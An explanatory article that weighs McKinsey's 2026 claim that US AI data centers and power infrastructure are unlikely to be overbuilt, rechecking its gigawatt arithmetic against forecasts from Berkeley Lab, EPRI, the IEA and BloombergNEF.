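# Is big tech overbuilding AI infrastructure? McKinsey's 2026 analysis and the evidence

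## What is being built, and how is it measured?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on these buildings and computers, while utilities plan power plants and transmission lines to supply them. People disagree about whether there will be enough paying demand for all of it. *Powering AI*, an article the consulting firm McKinsey published on July 31, 2026, concludes that overbuilding is unlikely. Much of the disagreement arises because forecasters use "gigawatt" to mean different things.

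### Inside the building

The computers are mounted in tall metal cabinets called racks. In an ordinary cloud data center, a rack draws 5 to 10 kilowatts and can be cooled with air. An AI rack holds graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. One Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs and draws about 142 kilowatts, according to *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026). Air can't remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid directly to the chips. The site also has storage, a network that connects the chips, cooling equipment, backup batteries and a substation that takes power from high-voltage lines. Many older data centers can't host this equipment without an extensive refit, which is one reason companies are building new ones while the old ones are still in use.

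The chips are used for training, which teaches a model by running enormous amounts of data through it, and for inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests. In training, thousands of chips work in lockstep, and their power draw can jump or fall by 30 to 60 percent within milliseconds as they move between phases of the calculation, according to McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*. Training doesn't require instant replies, so a training campus can be far from any city, wherever power is plentiful. Inference consists of many small, independent jobs and can run on older chips. It often has to be quick, which favors sites near users.

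Inference also leaves more computing power idle than training does. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, assumes that training servers run at 80 percent of their computing capability on average and inference servers at only 20 percent in 2030, though the laboratory says that reliable data are scarce. Idle chips are not necessarily a sign of overbuilding, since a service with enough servers for its busiest hour will have spare capacity at quieter times.

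Several kinds of company build, own or rent AI data centers. The hyperscalers are the few firms that run the largest cloud data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta, and Oracle is often included. They own many of their data centers and lease others from developers and property funds. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. AI developers like OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing capacity. A single project can involve many companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a case in which Anthropic leases more than 1 gigawatt of chip systems from Google and five data centers from Fluidstack, while five other companies have borrowed the money to construct the buildings. Data centers usually get their electricity from a local utility over the regional grid, though some campuses have their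 own gas turbines or fuel cells.

Forecasts differ on hyperscalers' share of US data center capacity, which makes it hard to say who is building what. McKinsey expects hyperscalers to take about 70 percent of forecast US capacity, owned or leased. *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, attributes 57 of 194 gigawatts to them in 2035, which is under 30 percent. The forecasts cover different years, but most of the gap probably comes from how they treat leasing. BloombergNEF sorts data centers by developer, so one that a property fund builds and Microsoft rents would not count as Microsoft's.

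### One campus, several sizes

A watt measures the rate at which something uses energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady 1 GW load uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

Van Nieuwerburgh works through the example of a campus that draws 200 MW in total. How much of that power reaches the computers depends on the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy the computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, the computers get one watt of every 1.2 the site draws, and the rest goes to cooling, conversion losses and other overhead.

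| Measure | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Total power demand | 200 MW | the starting assumption |
| IT load | 166.7 MW | 200 MW ÷ 1.2 |
| Racks | about 1,170 | 166.7 MW ÷ 142 kW |
| GPUs | about 84,000 | 1,170 × 72 |
| Electricity per year | 1.75 TWh | 200 MW × 8,760 hours |
| Cost | $8.2 billion | $2.2bn building + $0.4bn power connection + $5.6bn IT equipment |

The yearly electricity would supply about 170,000 average American households. The cost is $41 million per megawatt, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment.

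That two-thirds share fits Alphabet's reported spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking gear and 35 percent into data centers, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Alphabet generally expects the servers and networking gear to last six years and the data centers seven to 40, so most of the money goes to the assets with the shorter expected life. The $8.2 billion is best treated as approximate. The March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* reached the same $5.6 billion for equipment without counting racks, by assuming that 70 percent of the campus would hold training hardware at $40 million per megawatt.

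Figures in gigawatts can refer to IT load, total power demand or generating capacity. IT load is the power that the computing equipment draws, which makes it the natural measure for forecasting chip sales. Total power demand adds cooling and losses, and a utility has to deliver all of it. Generating capacity is the most that power plants can produce, and it has to exceed demand because plants break down and heat waves raise demand. With an illustrative margin of 15 percent, the example campus, which has an IT load of 167 MW and a total demand of 200 MW, would need 230 MW of generating capacity. Anyone who compared that capacity with the IT load would wrongly conclude that there was a 38 percent surplus.

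McKinsey uses all of these units in its article. It equates about 84 GW of new IT load by 2030 with about 120 GW of new total power demand, and separately says that the power sector could add more than 150 GW of capacity even if data center demand is low.

A data center's size can also mean the capacity of its utility connection, which it rarely uses in full. Smith and colleagues put average use at around 50 percent of that capacity, because of spare equipment and maintenance, though they note that this number is not well documented. Van Nieuwerburgh instead treats the 200 MW as a nearly continuous load. If 200 MW were the connection capacity and average use were 50 percent, the campus would use 0.88 TWh a year, half the figure in the table. A related ratio is the load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use. A campus that peaked at 200 MW with a load factor of 80 percent would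 use 1.4 TWh a year. Readers can't confidently convert between terawatt-hours and gigawatts without knowing which of these a forecaster assumed.

### How much there is now

The four biggest hyperscalers expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, also counts as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and reaches a total of $828 billion. Fitzgerald calculates that the four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined plan for the year fell by up to $5 billion between July and October because Microsoft cut its forecast by that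 amount. Microsoft made the cut because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so it isn't evidence of weaker demand.

Van Nieuwerburgh adds Oracle to the four companies and puts their combined spending at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026.

These sums measure American AI construction only loosely, because they cover the companies' worldwide operations and include some spending unrelated to AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. The sums can also omit relevant spending, such as what a landlord spends on a building that a hyperscaler will lease later.

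Estimates of US data center capacity differ by a factor of two:

- Cleanview, a company that tracks individual projects, listed 751 operating data centers with 31.3 GW in June 2026.
- Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, in *Powering Intelligence*, a study from the power industry's research institute EPRI, give 35–44 GW of IT capacity for 2024.
- Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft puts the installed base at about 50 GW, with another 36 GW under construction.
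- S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports 64.4 GW of grid power at the end of 2025, including cooling, lighting and cryptocurrency mining.

Most of this spread seems to come from differences in definition. S&P Global's figure grew by 25 percent in 2025, so it was about 52 GW a year earlier. That is 17 to 47 percent above the IT capacity in the EPRI study, about what cooling and other overheads might add. The 64.4 GW also can't be an average draw, since that would mean 564 TWh a year. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, which is an average draw of 22 GW. Cleanview's lower count is harder to reconcile with the others and may reflect how many operators publish their capacity.

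None of these totals is for AI alone. McKinsey's *Data center demands* puts worldwide demand for data center capacity in 2025 at 82 GW, of which 44 GW was for AI and 38 GW for everything else.

The campuses now being built are much larger than Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW example. In July 2026 Cleanview counted 571 data center buildings under construction on 276 US campuses. The largest campus, Meta's Hyperion, would reach 6,500 MW if Meta completes every phase, more than thirty times the capacity of the example.

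### Two ways to build too much

Overbuilding here means adding capacity that its owners later can't use at prices that cover its cost. McKinsey distinguishes two risks. Companies might build too many data centers for the demand for compute (the processing work that AI chips do), or the power industry might build too many plants and lines for the data centers that actually appear. People often conflate the two because a collapse in AI demand could cause both, but either can happen alone.

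If AI companies find fewer paying customers than they hoped and the 200 MW campus runs half empty, its owners have overbuilt data centers. The power plant built for the campus is still useful if the region was already short of electricity or old coal plants nearby are closing, because other customers can use the power that the campus doesn't take.

In the reverse case, a data center succeeds but some of the power plants built for it aren't needed. This can happen even if AI meets expectations. Suppose a developer wants one 200 MW campus and, unsure who can supply it soonest, asks a utility in each of three states. Each utility believes the request and adds 230 MW of generating capacity. The developer builds one campus, fills it with customers and makes money. The utilities have added 690 MW, but the campus needs only 230 MW. Unless other demand turns up in the other two states, the remaining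 460 MW may become stranded assets, which lose their use or income before their owners have recovered the cost. Something similar could happen if a campus installed its own gas turbines after the utility had already built for it.

An idle data center can also be misleading evidence of overbuilding. If a finished building is idle because its grid connection is late, the problem is a shortage of power, and customers may be waiting for the chips.

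These mismatches are likely because the two industries build at different speeds. Where power is available, a data center takes roughly one to two years. McKinsey gives 12 to 18 months as the time to market in unconstrained areas in 2022. BloombergNEF's more recent averages imply slightly longer construction times, about 2.3 years for hyperscalers and 2.7 years for other developers, after preparatory phases of 3 and 5.7 years respectively. A data center is on one site, usually has one owner, and much of it can be prefabricated, which McKinsey says can cut delivery times by up to half.

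Power lines have none of these advantages. A line crosses the land of many owners and sometimes several states, and any of them may object. McKinsey says new high-voltage lines can often take more than a decade. A power plant occupies a single site, but it needs permits, a grid connection, heavy equipment with long waiting lists and, if it burns gas, a pipeline. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, securing grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years. In northern Virginia, the largest US data center market, the wait for power has helped stretch a data center's time to market to 36 months or more.

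On Alphabet's six-year depreciation schedule, the $5.6 billion of equipment in the example campus loses about $930 million of book value every year, whether or not it has electricity. This gives developers a strong reason not to wait for power, and partly explains why they pay for gas turbines on their own sites. Utilities can't build transmission lines that quickly, so they have to commit to them based on a forecast. If a line takes ten years, the first chips it was meant to power will have reached the end of their working lives before it opens.

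## What did McKinsey conclude, and does its arithmetic hold?

Humayun Tai, Jesse Noffsinger, Sam DeFabrizio and Raissa Dantas of McKinsey wrote *Powering AI* for power companies, which have to decide how much to build for data centers that may not arrive. McKinsey considers whether developers are building too many data centers and whether the power industry is building too much to supply them, and answers both questions with "probably 'No.'" The authors expect electricity to run short within a few years, so they consider building too little the greater near-term risk for power companies.

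McKinsey thinks overbuilding is unlikely, though it calls the timing and extent of AI adoption "somewhat uncertain" and sees signs of a bubble in parts of the industry. Some of the press coverage left a different impression. The subheading of ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate* puts uncertainty about future demand first, so a reader who saw only the top of the article could easily think McKinsey hadn't made up its mind. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, led its summary with the risk of underbuilding. *Да вы стройте, стройте* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, drew on a report in The Register and said that expanding the US grid won't be a waste even if the AI bubble bursts. That is a fair account of what McKinsey says about power plants, but McKinsey doesn't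 say the same about data centers.

McKinsey's newsletter for chief executives blurs the same distinction. In *Emerging ideas for leaders*, Panas and Coggins (2026) raise the worry that the rush to build data centers reflects "irrational exuberance", but call the new research "reassuring" because the power infrastructure is unlikely to become stranded. That offers little reassurance to a company that has paid for the data centers.

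### The argument

The case has four steps:

1. Demand for AI compute will probably last. Companies are adopting AI, the models keep improving, and much of the spending comes from profitable hyperscalers or has customer contracts behind it.
2. Requests for grid connections greatly exaggerate what developers will build. They add up to nine times McKinsey's forecast for 2030, partly because developers ask for the same power in several places, so the backlog isn't evidence of a bubble.
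3. If AI demand disappoints anyway, other customers can use the new power plants and lines. McKinsey contrasts them with the fiber-optic cables of the early 2000s, which could only carry data.
4. The grid will be 30 to 55 GW short of generating capacity by 2030, as old coal and gas plants close while data centers open.

The claim that companies aren't building too many data centers depends almost entirely on demand lasting, and the evidence for that is mixed. McKinsey reports that 71 percent of organizations have had negative outcomes from using AI. More than half of the startups that first reached a billion-dollar valuation in 2025 were AI companies, and several of the most valuable had no commercial product. ITPro reported that most organizations using AI see good results, which is more positive than McKinsey's survey, where 39 percent reported a measurable effect on operating profit. McKinsey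 expects sustained growth "on balance," but it doesn't estimate what AI services will earn or how full the data centers will be, so skeptics have no figures to dispute.

If requests are inflated, companies will build fewer data centers than the requests suggest, which makes a glut less likely. But a utility that can't tell which requests are real will struggle to plan for demand. McKinsey acknowledges this problem and lists a higher risk of stranded costs among the consequences.

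The point about other uses is the strongest of the four because it could hold even if the demand forecast is badly wrong. But according to McKinsey's 2026 article *Data centers*, the United States once scaled its power infrastructure for growth that did not appear for two decades. Plants and lines built that early may eventually prove useful, but someone has to pay for them until then.

McKinsey calculates the predicted shortage from its own forecast of data center demand, so the shortage gives less independent support than it seems to. A utility that doubts the forecast should doubt the shortage too.

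### Three scenarios

McKinsey models three paths to 2035. In the accelerated-momentum scenario, chips and algorithms become more efficient, companies adopt AI faster than they now expect, and the industry avoids supply shortages. In the continued-momentum scenario, which McKinsey uses for its main figures, present trends continue with moderate bottlenecks in supply chains and infrastructure. In the constrained-growth scenario, adoption slows because of limited supplies, regulation, and public concern about privacy and the local effects of data centers. Community action over these local effects postponed 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026.

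Most of the obstacles in the constrained scenario would keep developers from building data centers, rather than leave finished ones empty. None of the three scenarios starts with companies that build and then fail to find enough paying customers. Privacy worries come closest, since they could put off users as well as regulators.

An earlier McKinsey article, from December 2025, comes closer to a real test. McKinsey expected worldwide power demand for inference to grow by 35 percent a year, from 21 GW in 2025 to 93 GW in 2030. It added that better chips, smaller models and leaner software, along with slow permitting and limited grid capacity, could reduce growth to between 4 and 7 percent a year, so that inference would need only 25 to 29 GW in 2030. If training and ordinary cloud computing still grew as forecast, total world demand would then be about 153 GW instead of 219 GW.

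The July scenarios treat efficiency differently. Before 2030 it appears only as a reason for faster growth, but after 2030 it also restrains power demand, as operators replace old chips with ones that do more computing per watt. Either effect is possible at any time. A more efficient chip uses less power per task, but it also makes each task cheaper, so people may run many more. McKinsey doesn't explain why the extra demand should outweigh the power savings for the next four years, when in December it thought the savings might be larger.

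### Rebuilding the gigawatts

McKinsey forecasts that IT load will grow 27 percent a year to reach 121 GW in 2030. Dividing 121 by 1.27 five times gives a starting point of about 37 GW in 2025. The increase is therefore 84 GW, which matches McKinsey's figure for new IT load, so this part of the arithmetic holds. The starting point is also plausible, though it is toward the bottom of the 35–44 GW range that Blanford and colleagues estimated for 2024, a year earlier.

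McKinsey estimates that the additional data centers would need 120 GW of power in total. This figure is easy to confuse with the 121 GW that all computing equipment, old and new, would draw in 2030. If the new data centers' ratio of total power to computing power applied to all data centers, total demand in 2030 would be about 173 GW.

The ratio is 1.43 watts of total power for each watt of IT load, which is high. A modern campus with a PUE of 1.2 would need only 101 GW for 84 GW of computing equipment. ServerNews's account of McKinsey's yearly building rate may help explain the remaining 19 GW. About 20 of every 30 GW goes to IT equipment, and the rest to cooling, power distribution and resilience. If "resilience" means spare capacity, part of McKinsey's "total power demand" is power that data centers reserve but don't normally draw. A utility that added its usual safety margin to that total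 would count some of the reserve twice.

This is how the growth would unfold at a constant 27 percent a year, with the 120 GW of total power demand divided in proportion:

| Year | IT load (GW) | IT load added (GW) | Total power demand added (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | – | – |
| 2026 | 47 | 10 | 14 |
| 2027 | 59 | 13 | 18 |
| 2028 | 75 | 16 | 23 |
| 2029 | 95 | 20 | 29 |
| 2030 | 121 | 26 | 37 |

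Because of rounding, the columns add up to slightly more than 84 and 120 GW.

McKinsey says the industry is building data centers at a rate that requires almost 30 GW of power a year. This is one of its most quoted numbers, but it looks odd beside the table. The 120 GW averages only 24 GW a year, and the addition for 2026 is 14 GW, about half the supposed current rate. Annual additions don't reach 29 GW until 2029.

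McKinsey may be counting construction starts. BloombergNEF puts construction times at 2.3 to 2.7 years, so a building begun in the second half of 2026 would open around the start of 2029. I think the number is more likely to be a ten-year average, since it appears in a sentence about the next decade.

If IT load rises sevenfold from 37 GW, it will reach about 259 GW in 2035. That is an average addition of 22 GW of IT load a year, or 32 GW of total power. If the true multiple is 6.5, which rounds to seven, the averages are 20 GW of IT load and 29 GW of total power, which match both McKinsey's "almost 30" and the split in ServerNews. McKinsey's figure is an average through 2035, not a measure of the capacity coming online now.

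Getting from 121 GW in 2030 to 259 GW in 2035 takes growth of about 16 percent a year. McKinsey presents this as a slowdown and attributes it to slower AI adoption, possible saturation in demand for chips, and the replacement of old equipment. Growth does slow in percentage terms, but the industry would add 138 GW of IT load in the five years after 2030, compared with 84 GW in the five years before. Even with a multiple of 6.5, it would add about 117 GW. Utilities and equipment makers have to supply gigawatts, so McKinsey's "slower growth" would require them to build more than they do now.

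### How can a low scenario need more than 150 GW?

McKinsey says that in a low scenario the power sector could add 150 GW or more of capacity by 2030 "to supply the IT load". That figure looks like a mistake, because new demand in the continued-momentum scenario is only 120 GW.

A difference in units must be part of the answer. McKinsey refers readers at this point to a sidebar called "Counting gigawatts". A reserve margin of 25 percent would turn 120 GW of demand into 150 GW of generating capacity, and solar farms would widen the gap further because their rated capacity is far above their average output. But units can't be the whole explanation, because changing them would raise the continued-momentum figure just as much as the low one.

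The numbers are most consistent if the low scenario is hardly lower than the others before 2030. If it added only 60 GW of IT load instead of 84 GW, total power demand would grow by about 86 GW, and 150 GW of new capacity would exceed that growth by 75 percent. McKinsey does say that the path to 2030 is "relatively certain in all scenarios", citing announced projects, secured grid connections and hyperscalers' spending plans.

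The 150 GW could also include the roughly 100 GW of generating capacity that McKinsey says companies have already committed to build. Adding the 30 to 55 GW shortfall to that gives 130 to 155 GW. If so, some of the 150 GW would replace retiring plants, and McKinsey's wording would be misleading because it assigns all of it to data centers.

If the scenarios stay close together until 2030, a utility can't learn much from them about the risk it faces this decade. Announced projects and spending plans are good evidence of what companies intend to build but much weaker evidence that customers will pay for it, and companies can cut their plans.

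### A forecast that keeps rising

McKinsey calls its 2030 forecast "relatively certain", but the figure has risen quickly. In September 2024, *How data centers and the energy sector can sate AI's hunger* projected that US demand would grow from 25 GW in 2024 to more than 80 GW in 2030. By December 2025, McKinsey expected 90 GW or more, with growth of about 22 percent a year, which implies a 2025 base of about 33 GW. The July forecast of 121 GW is a third higher than December's. Its starting point of 37 GW is close enough to 33 GW to suggest that both forecasts use the same unit.

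This revision accounts for most of the shortage that McKinsey now predicts. The December forecast implied about 57 GW of new IT load, or 81 GW of total power at the July ratio of 1.43. That is 39 GW less than the July figure of 120 GW. With the lower figure, McKinsey's calculation would give a range from a 9 GW surplus to a 16 GW shortfall, instead of a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW.

Tai's earlier work on electricity use was even more cautious. McKinsey's *Watts next for the United States?*, which summarizes an April 2025 article by Tai and coauthors, projects that data center electricity use will grow by 10.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2040. At that rate it would not quite triple in ten years, while the July article projects a sevenfold rise in IT load over the same ten years. Electricity use and IT load needn't grow at exactly the same rate, but no reasonable change in how heavily the equipment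 is used would explain so large a difference.

The new US figure of 121 GW is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey's world forecast of 82 GW in 2025 and 219 GW in 2030. Under the December figures, the United States would have about 40 percent of the total in both years, but the new figure raises its 2030 share to 55 percent. Either McKinsey now expects the United States to take a much larger share of the growth, or its world forecast is out of date.

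Other forecasters have made similar revisions. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* reports that BloombergNEF raised its 2035 projection from roughly 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW seven months later. McKinsey's implied 259 GW is a third higher than that, and the gap would be larger if BloombergNEF's number includes cooling. These revisions are evidence against the idea that forecasters have habitually exaggerated AI's need for power. They also show that ten-year forecasts deserve little confidence, since BloombergNEF's rose 83 percent in seven months.

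### What McKinsey keeps private, and what it sells

McKinsey doesn't publish its scenario model, the probability of each scenario or a full set of inputs, so outsiders can't check how it gets 121 GW from its assumptions about chips, customers and construction. They also can't tell whether "probably" means a 60 percent chance or a 95 percent chance, which matters a great deal to a utility considering a plant that will run for forty years.

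McKinsey's July forecast likely uses some of the same sources as its 2025 world forecast, which lists the firm's own Data Center Demand Model, reports from the research firms Gartner and IDC, and "Nvidia capital markets reports". Nvidia sells the chips whose future sales such a model has to predict. If the July forecast also uses Nvidia's reports, it partly reflects the expectations of a company that profits from the construction.

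McKinsey also earns money from the industries it writes about. Tai leads its energy and materials practice and has spent more than 25 years advising major utilities, renewable energy developers and other energy companies, according to McKinsey's *Humayun Tai* profile. Noffsinger serves utilities, technology providers and investors, and leads the development of the firm's analytics platform for electric power, according to McKinsey's *Jesse Noffsinger* profile. The firm sells modeling and benchmarking to power companies and advertises these services on its *Electric Power* pages. According to McKinsey's undated *Customer* page, the firm has done more than 250 customer-related projects with utility leaders over five years.

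McKinsey also has clients on the data center side. Its *Maria Goodpaster* profile lists work for a leading maker of data center equipment and advice to a hardware manufacturer on AI infrastructure products. Goodpaster also worked on *The cost of compute*, the 2025 article that contains McKinsey's global forecast.

These relationships probably give McKinsey information that outsiders lack, such as which projects have a tenant and which are speculative. They don't commit McKinsey to an optimistic forecast, since a utility afraid of overbuilding would also pay for advice. But they can make a forecast circular. In its article on data centers and energy innovation, McKinsey supports the claim that AI demand will last by citing conversations with clients, who increasingly believe that AI's impact is "here to stay". Some of those clients may well be making the investments that McKinsey then counts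 as evidence of demand.

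## Will data centers cause 75 percent of US power demand growth?

McKinsey expects data centers to cause about 75 percent of the growth in US power demand over the next decade. It gives no source or end year for this figure, and doesn't specify whether "power demand" means the electricity used over a year or the peak that power plants have to meet. McKinsey's September 2024 article on AI's hunger for power put the share at only 30 to 40 percent through 2030.

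Data centers would cause roughly 75 percent of US power demand growth if McKinsey's data center forecast is right and other electricity use keeps growing as slowly as it does now. The data center forecast is the more doubtful assumption. Most other published estimates of the share lie between a third and a little over half.

### What goes into the share

If data centers add D to demand and everything else adds R, the data center share of growth is D / (D + R). R covers factories, electric vehicles, heating, air conditioning and all other uses, minus savings from more efficient equipment. A forecaster can get a high share by expecting data center demand to grow a lot or other demand to grow little.

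Suppose data centers in a region add a steady 6 gigawatts (GW) of demand over five years, while everything else adds 2 GW on average. Much of that other demand comes from air conditioners and car chargers that run at the same hours, so it adds 6 GW at the region's peak. Over the next five years, data centers add only 3 GW, but electric cars spread and everything else adds 6 GW on average.

| What the forecaster counts | Data centers | Everything else | Data center share |
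|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly energy, five years | 6 GW | 2 GW | 75% |
| Peak demand, five years | 6 GW | 6 GW | 50% |
| Yearly energy, five years, twice as much other growth | 6 GW | 4 GW | 60% |
| Yearly energy, ten years | 9 GW | 8 GW | 53% |

The first three rows describe the same data centers. A utility deciding how many power plants to build needs the peak figure, but most published shares refer to yearly energy.

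### Shares from a third to a half

Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expect US data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. They expect all other uses to grow by 926 TWh, so data centers would account for 33 percent of total growth. A photo caption in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) gives a share above 40 percent over five years, attributed only to "researchers". The share would be 41 percent if data centers used 843 TWh, the top of the laboratory's range, and other growth stayed at 926 TWh.

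The 926 TWh is the weak part of this calculation because it is a remainder, not a direct forecast of demand from factories, vehicles and buildings. Smith and colleagues subtracted their own estimate for data centers from a forecast of total US demand by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. If NERC's total includes more data center demand than the laboratory's estimate, the calculation counts the difference as "everything else". By this calculation, other electricity use grows by 24 percent in six years, or about 3.6 percent a year, although it grew by only about 1 percent in 2025. The 33 percent share is therefore probably too low.

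The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reports a larger share. US electricity use rose 2 percent in 2025, and data centers contributed around half of the increase, according to its *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Each year's share also depends on the weather. A cold winter raised heating demand in 2025, so in a mild year the same data centers would have made up more than half of the growth.

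The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that US power demand will rise by more than 420 TWh in the five years to 2030. Data centers again account for about half of the increase. The rest comes from air conditioning, heat pumps, electric vehicles and industry, including new semiconductor and battery factories.

The IEA attributes a higher share of demand growth to data centers than the laboratory does, even though it expects only half as much data center growth, about 210 TWh between 2025 and 2030 compared with 415 TWh. Its share is higher because it also expects only about 210 TWh of growth from everything else. Combining the laboratory's forecast for data centers with the IEA's forecast for everything else gives a share of 66 percent, which is closer to McKinsey's figure than to the IEA's or the laboratory's.

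*Alarm check* (2026), from the Climate Leadership Council, a US policy group, covers a much longer period, from 2022 to 2050. It projects that US electricity use will grow by 2,311 TWh, with data centers accounting for 752 TWh, or about a third. The rest comes from homes and ordinary businesses (595 TWh), charging about 97 million electric vehicles (519 TWh), and industry (445 TWh).

Electric vehicles make a forecast's end year important. They used 12 TWh in 2024, according to Blanford and colleagues at EPRI, who don't expect them to overtake data centers until the middle or late 2030s. A forecast that stops in 2035 includes a decade of rapid data center construction but misses much of the growth in charging.

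The Council's data center estimate is also out of date. It uses Department of Energy projections through 2028 and an assumed curve for later years. Smith and colleagues now expect data centers to add 61 percent as much power demand in the six years to 2030 as the Council expects them to add in 28 years.

### How much electricity in 2030 and 2035?

Forecasters agree more closely on the share of US electricity that data centers will use in 2030. Blanford and colleagues expect 9 to 17 percent, and Smith and colleagues expect 9.5 to 15.3 percent. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy*, a note by Carter, King and colleagues (2026) from the research firm Rhodium Group, uses 10 percent as a baseline and 14 percent as a high case. BloombergNEF expects around 12 percent, according to Tom's Hardware.

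These percentages are not directly comparable because the forecasters assume different national totals. In EPRI's high scenario, data centers use 790 TWh, or 17 percent of US electricity. The laboratory's high figure is 843 TWh but only 15.3 percent, because NERC expects the whole country to use about 5,500 TWh. EPRI's percentage implies a national total of roughly 4,650 TWh, about 500 TWh more than in 2024, while its data centers would add about 600 TWh. Rounding makes this comparison imprecise, but EPRI's high scenario implies that data centers would account for well over 75 percent of demand growth.

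McKinsey's forecast of 121 GW of IT load in 2030 is near the top of the range in Blanford and colleagues' scenarios, which run from 56 to 132 GW of IT capacity. McKinsey's figures imply about 173 GW of total power demand, while Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers will need 148 GW of grid connections in 2030 if they use half of their connection capacity on average.

There are fewer forecasts for 2035, and they differ more. BloombergNEF's forecast of 194 GW would be about 20 percent of US electricity. Carter and colleagues use 12 percent as their baseline and 18 percent as their high case.

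| Forecaster | Date | Period | Data center figure | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | September 2024 | to 2030 | 30–40% of growth | power demand | own model |
| Blanford and colleagues (EPRI) | February 2026 | 2030 | 9–17% of US use | yearly energy | construction projects |
| Carter and colleagues | April 2026 | 2030; 2035 | 10–14%; 12–18% of US generation | yearly energy | assumed growth rates |
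| Smith and colleagues (Berkeley Lab) | June 2026 | 2024–2030 | 33% of growth; 9.5–15.3% of US use in 2030 | yearly energy | chip shipments |
| BloombergNEF, in Tom's Hardware | July 2026 | 2035 | 194 GW; 20% of US use | capacity; yearly energy | construction projects |
| McKinsey | July 2026 | next decade | 75% of growth | not stated | own model |
| Climate Leadership Council | August 2026 | 2022–2050 | 33% of growth | yearly energy | older projections, extended |
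| IEA | 2026 | 2025 | about 50% of growth | yearly energy | estimate of actual use |
| IEA | 2026 | 2025–2030 | about 50% of growth | yearly energy | forecast by sector |

### Three ways to count

**Chip shipments.** Smith and colleagues start from market researchers' data on how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship. They add each year's shipments to the equipment already running and subtract machines past their assumed lifetime, which is five years for AI servers. They multiply the number of machines by the average power each one draws, then add cooling and other overhead. The advantage of this method is that it doesn't count data centers that have been planned but not built, because a data center can't run without chips.

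An AI server's average power is hard to know. In a simplified example, a server draws 10 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. If it works 20 percent of the time, it averages 3.6 kilowatts. If it instead draws 3 kilowatts when idle and works 30 percent of the time, it averages 5.1 kilowatts, which is 42 percent more. When the laboratory made similar changes to its assumptions about servers that answer users' requests, its forecast for 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh. In 2024 it assumed these servers worked 40 percent of the time, and it has since halved that figure on the advice of industry experts.

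Chip shipments are also uncertain. Analysts often estimate them by dividing chip revenue by an assumed average price, and they can see firm orders only six months to two years ahead. Recent forecasts of 2030 AI chip shipments are as much as 50 percent below earlier ones, even though expected revenue has risen, because manufacturers are selling fewer but larger chips. The laboratory assumes that every custom AI chip goes to the United States, which overstates the US total because Google runs some of its own in Asia and Europe. Assuming that AI servers last one year less would lower the forecast by 59 TWh. The model leaves out any new shortage of grid power, so it can count chips that are still waiting for electricity.

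**Construction projects.** Blanford and colleagues list the data centers that are operating, under construction or planned in each state, and make different assumptions about how many unfinished ones developers will complete. Unlike estimates based on chip shipments, this method shows where the demand will appear. But it tends to count projects that developers later cancel, and it can overstate how much power the finished ones draw from the grid, because a new campus fills up gradually and may generate some of its own power. EPRI's researchers warn against treating announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand.

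Counting projects is also less reliable over ten years than over four. Most data centers that will open in 2035 are at an early stage or haven't been proposed yet, so forecasters have to guess. According to Tom's Hardware, BloombergNEF's increase to 194 GW came from projects entering the development pipeline, not from more buildings under construction.

**Utility forecasts.** A third group of forecasters adds up what utilities expect. The consulting firm Grid Strategies gets its data center share of 55 percent this way. Utilities know their own customers and forecast every kind of demand, so their figures can supply both the data center growth and the total growth needed to calculate the share. But adding their forecasts together can count the same campus more than once. Carter and colleagues say that forecasts based on connection requests are too high. The effect on the share is harder to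 predict, because inflated forecasts of factory demand would lower it.

Blanford and colleagues found that their 2026 range roughly matches the laboratory's December 2024 forecast through 2028, though one is based on counts of buildings and the other on counts of chips. Because the methods differ, this agreement is more persuasive than agreement between two forecasters who track the same projects. No similar comparison is available for 2035.

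### What electricity use shows so far

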